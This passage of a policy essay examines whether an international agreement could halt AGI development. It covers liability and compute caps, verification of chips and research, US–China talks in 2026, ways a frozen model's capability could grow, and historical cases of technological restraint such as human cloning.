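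Aguirre acknowledges that a cap is unlikely to prevent AGI unless it is quite low. The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence, and liability to discourage AGI. If a system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, its developers would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless. All the companies involved would share responsibility, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A system that lacked one of the three properties would face milder rules. Licensing would come later because legislation takes longer.

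Such liability rules might well persuade a company not to build AGI. They would do much less to stop a government that wanted AGI for its armed forces, since governments decide when they can be sued. Aguirre's plan therefore depends on governments not wanting AGI, whereas the MIRI draft is written for the case where some do and includes measures to detect any attempt to build it.

### What inspectors could find

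To reassure an agreement's members, verification must detect any project large enough to build AGI in time for other countries to stop it, even if it misses some smaller violations. The table shows what the main methods could contribute.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power monitoring | Large data centres | Small or scattered sites |
| Chip registers and factory monitoring | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before the records began |
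| Inspection of declared sites | Illegal training on registered chips | Anything at an undeclared site |
| Controls built into chips | Chips that someone has moved or connected illegally | Older chips, and tampering by a skilled state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Sites also get harder to find as chips improve. With as much computing per watt as Colossus 2, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 8 megawatts, as much as many ordinary industrial sites use. This is one reason the draft bans work on more efficient chips.

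At a declared site, inspectors would have to distinguish training a model from running one. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running did, so inspectors could require slow cables. They could also measure the site's power use and repeat some of the declared computations to check that the results matched. Inspectors would still learn little about what a permitted model was being asked to do.

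Chips could do some of the checking themselves. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a coded message within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. A chip could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working when its licence expires. Aguirre thinks existing chips already have the hardware for a first version of such controls. But Scher and colleagues expect that controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they would keep inspectors on site until then. Their caution seems right, because without inspectors a government that secretly defeated the controls would face no other check.

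Research is hardest to inspect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview many of them and notice if some disappeared from their usual jobs. The draft agreement would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI without attracting attention. AI models can also now do part of the work, so a secret project may need fewer of the people inspectors would be watching.

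Another weakness of the draft is that the council must unanimously approve each surprise inspection. The draft allows up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Blocking one would arouse suspicion, and the two countries would keep spying on each other, but they would still be the hardest to inspect even though they are the most able to build AGI.

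### How long an agreement could last

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the difficulty of monitoring research may determine how long an agreement can last, because better algorithms make any hidden chips more useful each year. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a hidden project with 10% of a paused leader's compute will match the leader's models in a little over two years, and one with 1% will match them in about four and a half years.

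These figures depend heavily on the rate of progress. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, the hidden project would need one year with 10% of the compute and two years with 1%. At 1.35-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for very small training runs, it would need about 8 and 15 years. By then, the hidden project would only have matched the level at which the leader stopped. If that level were far below AGI, the agreement could last considerably longer, which is a good reason to start early.

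Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer. He thinks a pause of several decades could fail because research is hard to police. He also worries that if governments could not check one another's research, mutual suspicion would lead some to continue in secret, break the agreement early or never sign it.

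The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also bans the research. They point out that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publishing dangerous work would slow it a great deal. Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about such a ban when a government sincerely enforces it at home. His main worry is that a foreign government might secretly sponsor the research it has promised to stop. A secret programme could not draw on an open scientific community, so it would probably progress more slowly than the industry does now. A delay of ten years or more therefore seems possible, but it would depend on secret research being slow, which inspectors could not confirm.

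A further problem arises if the agreement is supposed to end once AGI is safe. Someone would have to see how a proposed system worked to judge whether it was safe enough to build. A national regulator can keep a company's secrets from its competitors, but an international regulator would employ people from rival countries, so each government would expect its secrets to leak. Leaked methods would help any hidden projects and shorten the pause. A simple ban on progress avoids this problem, but Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to accept a ban with no plan for ending it.

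### Concentrated power

An agency that could reliably find every secret AI project would have alarming powers. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to detect illegal research would be much more frightening than that needed to track chips. He worries most about countries merging their AI work into a single project, and about one country or alliance gaining overwhelming military power, possibly with the help of AI, and using it to stop everyone else.

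Carlsmith worries much less about ordinary domestic regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft without building any, so the power to forbid a technology need not include the power to use it. Internationally, the two powers are harder to separate because no neutral body exists that the United States and China would both trust. He also warns that a democracy could lose its lead to an authoritarian rival during a pause.

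Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their system, but argue that the present course is worse. They think that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks leaving AI companies alone would keep power dispersed. It is a weaker defense of a permanent agreement, because a surveillance system that seems tolerable for ten years gives governments many more opportunities for abuse over a hundred.

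### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might also hold each other back without a formal agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that the threat of rivals sabotaging its most advanced AI projects could deter a country from racing ahead. Carlsmith grants that this could arise naturally from existing rivalries, without a new institution. He mainly objects that it seems dangerously unstable, since it works only while countries cannot defend their projects well. It could also start a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the risk of such attacks by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. That might make the world safer, but it would also weaken the threat meant to slow American AI development.

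### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and to open a channel for discussing serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the new working-level contacts were important.

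That same week, leaders discussed AI at the United Nations. Aguirre (2026) describes the main events in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group he runs. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The countries that signed the declaration could help enforce a treaty, but without the United States and China they could not stop the leading developers.

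Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

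The military agreement restricts how governments use AI, so a country could comply with it while building AGI as fast as possible. Bessent said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. American chip controls limit AI development, but only China's, and China has not agreed to them.

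The talks could still lead to something stronger. Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between the two governments as preparation for a treaty, and imagine negotiations that begin with transparency and become more demanding over time. An incident channel could also make it less likely that one government mistakes the other's accident for an attack. But it does not require either side to reveal where its chips are, which inspectors would need to know first.

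Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told Canadian members of parliament that the world did not yet have the ability or political will to halt frontier development and verify the halt, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He wanted countries to build that ability now so that they could choose a halt later. Building it requires much less commitment from governments than a treaty does, since a government that doubts the danger could still support the work as a precaution.

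Others think a treaty is premature. When the political scientist Francis Fukuyama backed one in June 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compared the idea to banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet engines ran 17 years later, in 1937, so the ban would have covered a machine that nobody could yet describe in detail. That would be a good reason to wait if AGI were as far away and its failures were as limited as a plane crash. But many forecasters expect AGI within a year or two. Engineers also learned to make jets safe partly by studying crashes, but if the worst AGI accident could be irreversible, rules written afterwards would come too late.

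### What "indefinitely" demands

The MIRI draft has no expiry date, but governments would have to keep choosing to obey it. If there is a 10% chance in each presidential term that the United States will leave, the chance that it stays for twelve terms, or 48 years, is about 28%. If the chance of leaving is 2% a term, the chance that it stays is about 78%. China would have to stay too. The Chinese government does not face competitive elections, but a new leader could change its policy.

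The rules would also have to change as technology improved. The council must decide unanimously, so either the United States or China can block any change to the limits. This protects the agreement from being weakened, but it also lets either country prevent the limits from being lowered. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower them in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval. A government could therefore escape the treaty without leaving it, by vetoing every reduction until better algorithms made the old limits ineffective. A safer rule would lower the limits automatically each year unless every member of the council agreed to keep them.

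New members would bring similar difficulties. As costs fall, more countries will probably become able to build AGI, and the agreement would have to include them or stop them by force. The draft gives members access to AI chips and denies it to outsiders, which is a strong incentive to join as long as members control the supply. Powerful newcomers might demand seats on the council, and each seat would add another veto.

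Governments would also have to keep believing that AGI is dangerous. If an agreement works, nobody sees an AGI cause a catastrophe, and later leaders may conclude that their predecessors exaggerated the danger. Smaller accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could remind people of the risk, but they could equally suggest that it is manageable. Meanwhile, people would continue to die of diseases that AGI might have cured.

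Carlsmith tries to weigh these drawbacks. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both these deaths and this risk, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. By this reasoning, the case for continuing the pause would weaken if the research either succeeded or stopped making progress.

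He goes further and writes that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that humanity won't have that option anyway because restraint will be too imperfect. The second claim is close to a claim of inevitability, but his evidence for it is mostly about the difficulty of policing research. That difficulty makes a very long pause unlikely under present conditions, but it doesn't show that verification could never improve or that secret research would always progress fast enough to matter.

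Inertia might help an agreement last. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause meant to be brief could turn into a lasting ban, and gives examples of bans that governments may keep for as long as they can enforce them. Opponents of an existing agreement would have to persuade several governments to take a visible risk, while its supporters would only have to prevent a change.

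Members could also make leaving harder. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could also need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so a country that left would soon lose the use of them. These measures would mainly protect against an open departure, and would do little against a secret project that used older chips or a new method that needed very few chips.

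An agreement would be most stable if secret research progressed slowly, the major powers all feared AGI more than they feared one another, and members benefited from staying. It would most likely break down because of a breakthrough in algorithms, a war over Taiwan, or a government convinced that it could control AGI and that its rivals were already cheating. The seventh premise is right about 2026, since neither the United States nor China has accepted an international limit on how capable its AI may become. It is much less certain over the long run, because a ten-year agreement could give governments time to develop better inspection and decide whether to renew it.

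## Capability growth under a ban on frontier training

If governments stopped frontier training runs, people would still have the models they had already trained. They could write better software around those models, run them for longer, use them to train smaller models or connect them to specialised systems. The eighth premise of the argument for inevitability is that capability would gradually reach AGI by routes like these. All of them could raise capability even if training never became cheaper.

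### Improving a model after training

Improvements made after training are hard to compare with bigger training runs because different tests use different scales. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute *C* and then adds a technique that raises its score. If a model without the technique would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score, the gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means the technique raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

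"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" uses other researchers' results to calculate the gain from techniques that improve a model after its initial training. A gain of 5 means that matching the improvement would take five times as much training computation. Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and some above 20, and any extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests. LATS, an early example of scaffolding (software that gives a model tools, memory, plans or other models to work with), had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but it used about 80 times as much computation to run.

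Those figures are now mostly of historical interest because developers already train models to reason step by step and sell them with elaborate scaffolds. A model frozen in late 2026 would therefore already have most of these gains. The unit can also be misleading, since a huge gain may only mean that extra training compute barely raises scores on a particular test. One combination of techniques had an estimated gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of their estimates implausibly high.

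Scaffolds still make a large difference. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) changed only the scaffold and moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on a test for AI assistants. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that averaged 48.8% on four tests without one. The scaffolds raised its score by 27.5 points on average, and with the best of them it outscored the full GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on every test. Under a ban, however, the strongest model would have no stronger model to write its scaffolds.

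In a separate study, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that changing the scaffold sometimes gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, though some scaffolds made particular models worse. They had too little data over time to tell how much room for improvement remains.

There are some signs of a ceiling on gains from scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected programming scores for the same models with different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, while scores for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Better models may need less help, but scores also bunch together as they approach 100%. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds but found no such rule. On harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model in Starace's study gained the most from scaffolding.

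Teams of agents are a more ambitious kind of scaffold. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same amount of compute. Teams did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but up to 70% worse on planning, where each step depends on the last. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent's accuracy was above about 45%.

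Results from late 2026 are also mixed. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that one team of ten agents beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of 12 tasks. On one task, a team of 100 did far worse than smaller teams that used the same total number of agents. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams beat single agents at programming, but at a much higher cost. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) held the number of model calls fixed and found no significant advantage for the team. Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork therefore probably comes from extra computation.

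### Running a model for longer

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. A model uses more of it when it reasons for longer, tries again after a mistake or produces many answers to choose from. A developer can often train a smaller model and run it for longer to get the same result as a larger model run briefly.

Ord (2025) reports in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that increasing inference compute tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pretraining compute 3 to 10 times, though the gains often level off after a few more tenfold increases. Rules based on training compute could therefore fail to cover some very capable systems. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. At these rates, that much extra inference would match 81 to 10,000 times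 the training compute, so Ord's thousandfold figure is plausible if the gains don't level off first.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this argument on public results. He estimates that a model needs about 25 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, to match one trained with ten times the compute. The token counts in his main example differ by a factor of only 14, so the true figure may be lower. He found diminishing returns in every period he examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concludes that training thresholds are still useful, but his data were limited and did not cover the gains from producing many answers and choosing the best.

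How much a model gains from more inference compute depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 study mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a small set of very hard mathematics problems. On a medical test, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

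The most striking gains were in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them, and reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. At the smaller budget, the length had been doubling every 4.7 months as new models came out, so the sevenfold increase was equivalent to about 13 months of progress. But an agent can easily check whether it has broken into a system, and AISI thinks gains may be weaker where feedback is delayed, noisy or missing.

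A frozen model would eventually reach a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues found that on the hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than newer ones did. Ruiloba Portilla found that the most useful number of tokens generally rose with each generation. A ban on frontier training would end the supply of new generations, and buying more chips would not move the plateau, though better training after the main run might.

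Even before the plateau, systems improved this way are expensive to run. Ord points out that if each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A government might pay to use such a system on a few important problems long before any company could afford to replace its staff with it. The expense would delay much of AGI's effect on the economy, but it would not prevent a system from meeting the definition of AGI.

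### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a stronger model, called the teacher, answers many questions, often with its reasoning written out. A developer then trains a second model, called the student, on those answers. The student can be much smaller than the teacher because it learns from the teacher's solutions instead of having to find its own.

An early example was Orca, a small model further trained on outputs from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This further training used about 2.5% as much compute as the original training, and Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that getting the same improvement by scaling up the original training would have taken about 10 times as much compute.

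DeepSeek got more impressive results by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written out by its reasoning model R1. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without R1's examples, that model solved 47.0%.

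Distillation matters for a ban because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, it separates what a model can do from the compute used in its own training run. A small model could therefore be more capable than its training compute suggests. But ordinary distillation transfers existing capabilities to models that need less compute, without making the best model more capable.

A student model can surpass its teacher if the training data contain something better than the teacher's unaided answers. For example, in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, a neural network guided a search through possible moves, and the search found better moves than the network could choose alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict those moves and the winners of the games, then repeated the process with the improved network. According to Ord, after 36 hours AlphaGo Zero surpassed the program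 that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating with search was 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The final network's rating without search was 3,055, so training had not given it the full benefit of search.

The extra information came from search and from the rules of Go, which determine the winner. Language models can sometimes get similar information by checking their work. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a small model learned to program from a larger model's solutions. Its score rose by 14 percentage points when it learned from unchecked solutions and by about 31 when a computer first ran them and removed the failures.

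Ord thought that repeating this process with language models could greatly speed up progress towards AGI, but he noted in 2025 that no company had visibly made it work. Ruiloba Portilla calls the recent evidence circumstantial. Running models has become much cheaper, which makes it easier to produce the training examples, but nobody outside the companies can see whether the process is improving each new model. A student model might also be unable to learn everything its teacher can do. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) suggests that reproducing a scaffold's results might take a larger model or more reasoning steps.

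Answers can be checked reliably in much of mathematics and programming, but there is no reliable way to check whether a business strategy or a diplomatic proposal is wise. Under a ban, distillation could therefore produce extraordinary ability in some fields and little improvement in others. Distillation also uses training compute, so a strict cap could limit how often a developer repeated it.

### Combining narrow systems

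In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that companies could achieve general capability by building many services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit, rather than a single general-purpose agent. He called the complete collection Comprehensive AI Services. It would include services that develop new services, so it could keep gaining capabilities without any one system having broad goals of its own.

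Drexler proposed a collection of AI services partly as a safer alternative to AGI. But a complete collection would itself qualify as AGI, whether or not it contained a single agent. So a ban only on general-purpose models might prevent one design for AGI without preventing AGI.

Specialised tools can make a language model more capable. Toolformer, a small language model from 2023, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Davidson and colleagues report that it beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. None of the five tools was generally intelligent. But Toolformer, which decided when to use each one, was itself a general language model, and it improved only on tasks that suited the tools.

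The main objection to Drexler's proposal is that the coordinating layer would itself have to be general. It would have to divide an unfamiliar task into parts, choose a service for each, notice when a result is wrong and recognise when no suitable service exists. Kim and colleagues found that mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work. Current models are imperfect coordinators. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that, in very large scaffolds, they give other agents overly specific instructions or wrongly conclude that something is impossible.

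This objection seems right, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2019, when developers had no general system that could coordinate the services. A ban starting now would leave them with several. How far this route could go depends mainly on how well existing models can coordinate the services and on how much work has no suitable service. Aguirre also wants people to combine AI tools into larger systems, but with human oversight. If people do the coordinating, the combined system is not AGI, because people still do an essential part of the cognitive work.

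### How far a frozen model might go

Suppose a ban freezes the best model, and someone then invents a scaffold as useful as LATS, with a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Users can also run the model for longer. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a 5.2-fold increase in training compute. The table shows the total gain both if the two improvements multiply and if they overlap completely, in which case only the larger one counts.

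| Inference compute at which gains stop | Gains multiply | Gains overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 52 | 10 |
| 100 times today's | 270 | 27 |
| 10,000 times today's | 7,200 | 720 |

We can convert these gains into time by comparing them with how fast frontier developers have been improving. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and Ho's best guess is that better methods multiply that by another ten, for a combined 50-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about 7 months of ordinary progress, and a 7,200-fold gain about 27 months. If better methods contribute only a factor of two a year, the range is 1 to 4 years.

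The lower figures seem more realistic. LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute, which at Ruiloba Portilla's rate would be worth 23 times the training compute. This exceeds the minimum tenfold gain that Davidson and colleagues found, so counting the scaffold and the extra inference separately could count the same improvement twice. They also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* concluded that existing data could not show how well the techniques combine and called for experiments. It would also be unusual for gains to continue up to 10,000 times today's inference compute.

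On the other hand, the example includes only one new scaffold and leaves out distillation and specialised tools. A ban could last decades, giving people time to invent many more scaffolds. The conversion also assumes that improvements on tests reflect general ability. A frozen model might lack some skill, such as learning from months of experience on a job, that no amount of extra running time would provide.

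The eighth premise is therefore much stronger for a ban that starts late. If the frozen model is a year of ordinary progress away from AGI, which is close to what many forecasters now expect, these routes could quite possibly lead to AGI. If it is five years away, they probably could not without large advances in training methods as well.

### What different bans would leave open

A government that wanted to prevent this gradual growth could limit training compute, total compute, demonstrated capability or research. Each leaves different gaps.

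| Rule | Better scaffolds | Longer running | Distillation | Combined narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Open | Open | Open for small students | Open if each system is small |
| Cap on training and running compute | Mostly open | Limited | Open for small students | Limited if the cap covers the whole combination |
| Limit on demonstrated capability | Covered if testers use the best scaffolds | Covered if tests allow enough compute | Covered | Covered if testers examine the whole combination |
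| Ban on research | Slowed | Open | Slowed, though known methods remain | Open for permitted applications |

A cap on training compute is the easiest limit to define, but it leaves the most ways to increase capability. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the training thresholds in the EU's AI Act and a revoked American order imposed no duties on inference. The EU has partly filled this gap with a code of practice for general-purpose models that, according to Ord, requires developers to account for inference compute. A separate cap on later training, like the one in the MIRI draft, would limit large-scale distillation but not scaffolds that need no training.

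A cap that also counted the compute used to run models, as Aguirre proposes, would limit the trade that Ord describes. It would be harder to enforce, because developers can spread inference across many data centres, while training works best in one place. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that fifteen relied on technology already in commercial use. None would work adequately against a capable state that ran the models itself. The cap could therefore restrain ordinary companies much sooner than it could reassure rival governments.

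A limit on capability comes closest to what governments care about, because it applies however a system gained its abilities. But measured capability depends on the test. With a small budget, AISI would have concluded that the best models could do only two-hour cybersecurity tasks, when they could do 14-hour ones. Someone may also invent a better scaffold after the test, making the system more capable than it was when tested. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with restrictions starting well below the level that worries regulators. The buffer would have to be large for AGI, since a developer has to build a system before anyone can test it.

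A ban on research would slow the invention of scaffolds and training methods, but it would not stop anyone from running an existing model for longer. Existing models could also do some of the forbidden research. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem that many people had already worked on. The best agents, which used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were more cost-effective than people up to a budget of about $3,000 but fell behind at larger budgets. Newer models are better at research, but the result suggests that a fixed set of models may run out of improvements it can find. Smaller laboratories might struggle too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that many of the most notable innovations came from the companies with the most compute.

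The rules would work better together. A cap on training would hold back new frontier models, a cap on the compute used to run models would limit what people could do with existing ones, and capability tests would catch some of the advances that the caps didn't prevent. If the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are close enough to AGI, governments would also have to restrict who could run them and for how long.

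## What restraint in other technologies shows

Any combination of these rules would have to last for decades, and many people doubt that a ban on something so valuable could last that long. The ninth premise of the argument for inevitability is that the technologies people have held back are too unlike AGI to offer much hope. Whether that is true depends partly on which cases we count.

### How researchers have chosen the cases

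Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, compiled the broadest list of promising technologies that people had delayed, abandoned or never built, for whatever reason. Maas made the list for *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog. It was preliminary and had about 160 candidates, many of which Maas cautioned needed much more investigation.

Some of the cases are military projects, such as Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Others have nothing to do with caution. The flying shuttle did not appear until 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

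Maas concluded that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict, and often better than people expected at the time. That may well be right, but we can't use such a broad list to judge how often people give up something they badly want. It includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, for example, even though the technology was not ready. Maas also attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, although weak batteries were a more obvious problem.

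The research group AI Impacts used a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. By 2023, its researcher Jeffrey Heninger had investigated solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, estimates the lost value at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering and $1–10 trillion in total for challenge trials of covid vaccines.

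In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa concluded from these cases that social norms can be a very strong deterrent, especially when regulators enforce them. Korzekwa's biggest doubt was about who would have received the value of these technologies. Earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from them. Any one decision-maker may therefore have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

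Lovely's 2025 essay in the Guardian also appealed to history, but it was an opinion piece and did not try to estimate how often restraint succeeds. The technology writer Kevin Kelly came closer to a count and reached the opposite conclusion. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, he searched the last thousand years for official bans on a particular technology by a nation, culture or religious group, and found about 40. He judged that such bans are rare and hard to enforce, and that they only postpone a technology.

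Maas and Kelly even use the same case for opposite purposes. Maas counts Tokugawa Japan's ban on firearms as 250 years of restraint, while Kelly counts it as a century-long ban that eventually failed. The details of individual cases are therefore more useful than the totals.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with a cell from the animal they wanted to copy, gave it a jolt of electricity and put the embryo into a sheep's uterus. This worked after about 250 failures.

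The law professor Henry Greely (2020) recounts in *Human reproductive cloning* that governments rushed to ban human cloning, and several people announced they would do it anyway. Two fertility doctors promised a human clone within two years. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed aliens had told them to clone people, ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped them. They later claimed to have produced 14 cloned children, but would not let anyone test the children. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, it seemed "almost inevitable" around 2000 that rogue scientists would soon start cloning people.

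For the next sixteen years, technical difficulty was enough to prevent human cloning. A South Korean scientist reported cloned human embryos in 2004, but his claim was fraudulent, and nobody really succeeded until Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in 2013. Mitalipov wanted stem cells for medicine and did not try to start a pregnancy. In 2018 a Chinese group reported the first two cloned monkeys, which made a cloned child look much more feasible.

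Only the years since 2013 really test people's restraint. Greely knew of nobody who had tried to make a cloned baby in that time, or even announced a plan to. Greely called this a mystery because there were still grieving parents, ambitious scientists and egocentric billionaires, and many countries had never banned cloning. Futurism reports that 46 countries ban all human cloning and another 32 ban it for reproduction. The United States has no federal law against it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning*.

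Part of the explanation is probably that cloning a person would be horrible to attempt and bring little reward. Producing the two monkeys took 417 eggs and 63 surrogate mothers. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* describes a later experiment in which researchers put 325 embryos into 65 surrogates and got 16 pregnancies. The National Academies' *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) warned that many defects in cloned animals appear late in pregnancy or after birth, whereas most errors in ordinary reproduction happen so early that the woman may never know she was pregnant.

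The medical reason for cloning embryos had also weakened. In 2006 and 2007, scientists learned to turn ordinary skin cells into cells similar to embryonic stem cells. This was much simpler than cloning and needed no eggs.

As far as anyone knows, the restraint has been complete. But Barnett and colleagues reasonably argue that this proves little, because almost nobody had to give up anything valuable.

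### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child can pass on to later generations. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists described how to use CRISPR, a tool for cutting and rewriting DNA. Scientists and ethicists broadly agreed that it was too early to try it in a pregnancy. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born later.

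China had no law against this at the time, so the authorities charged him with practising medicine without a licence, according to Soni (2024) in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. He went to prison for three years. China later banned the implantation of edited embryos in its civil and criminal codes, as Zou, Li and Tao (2025) explain in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. They cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries, which found that 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it.

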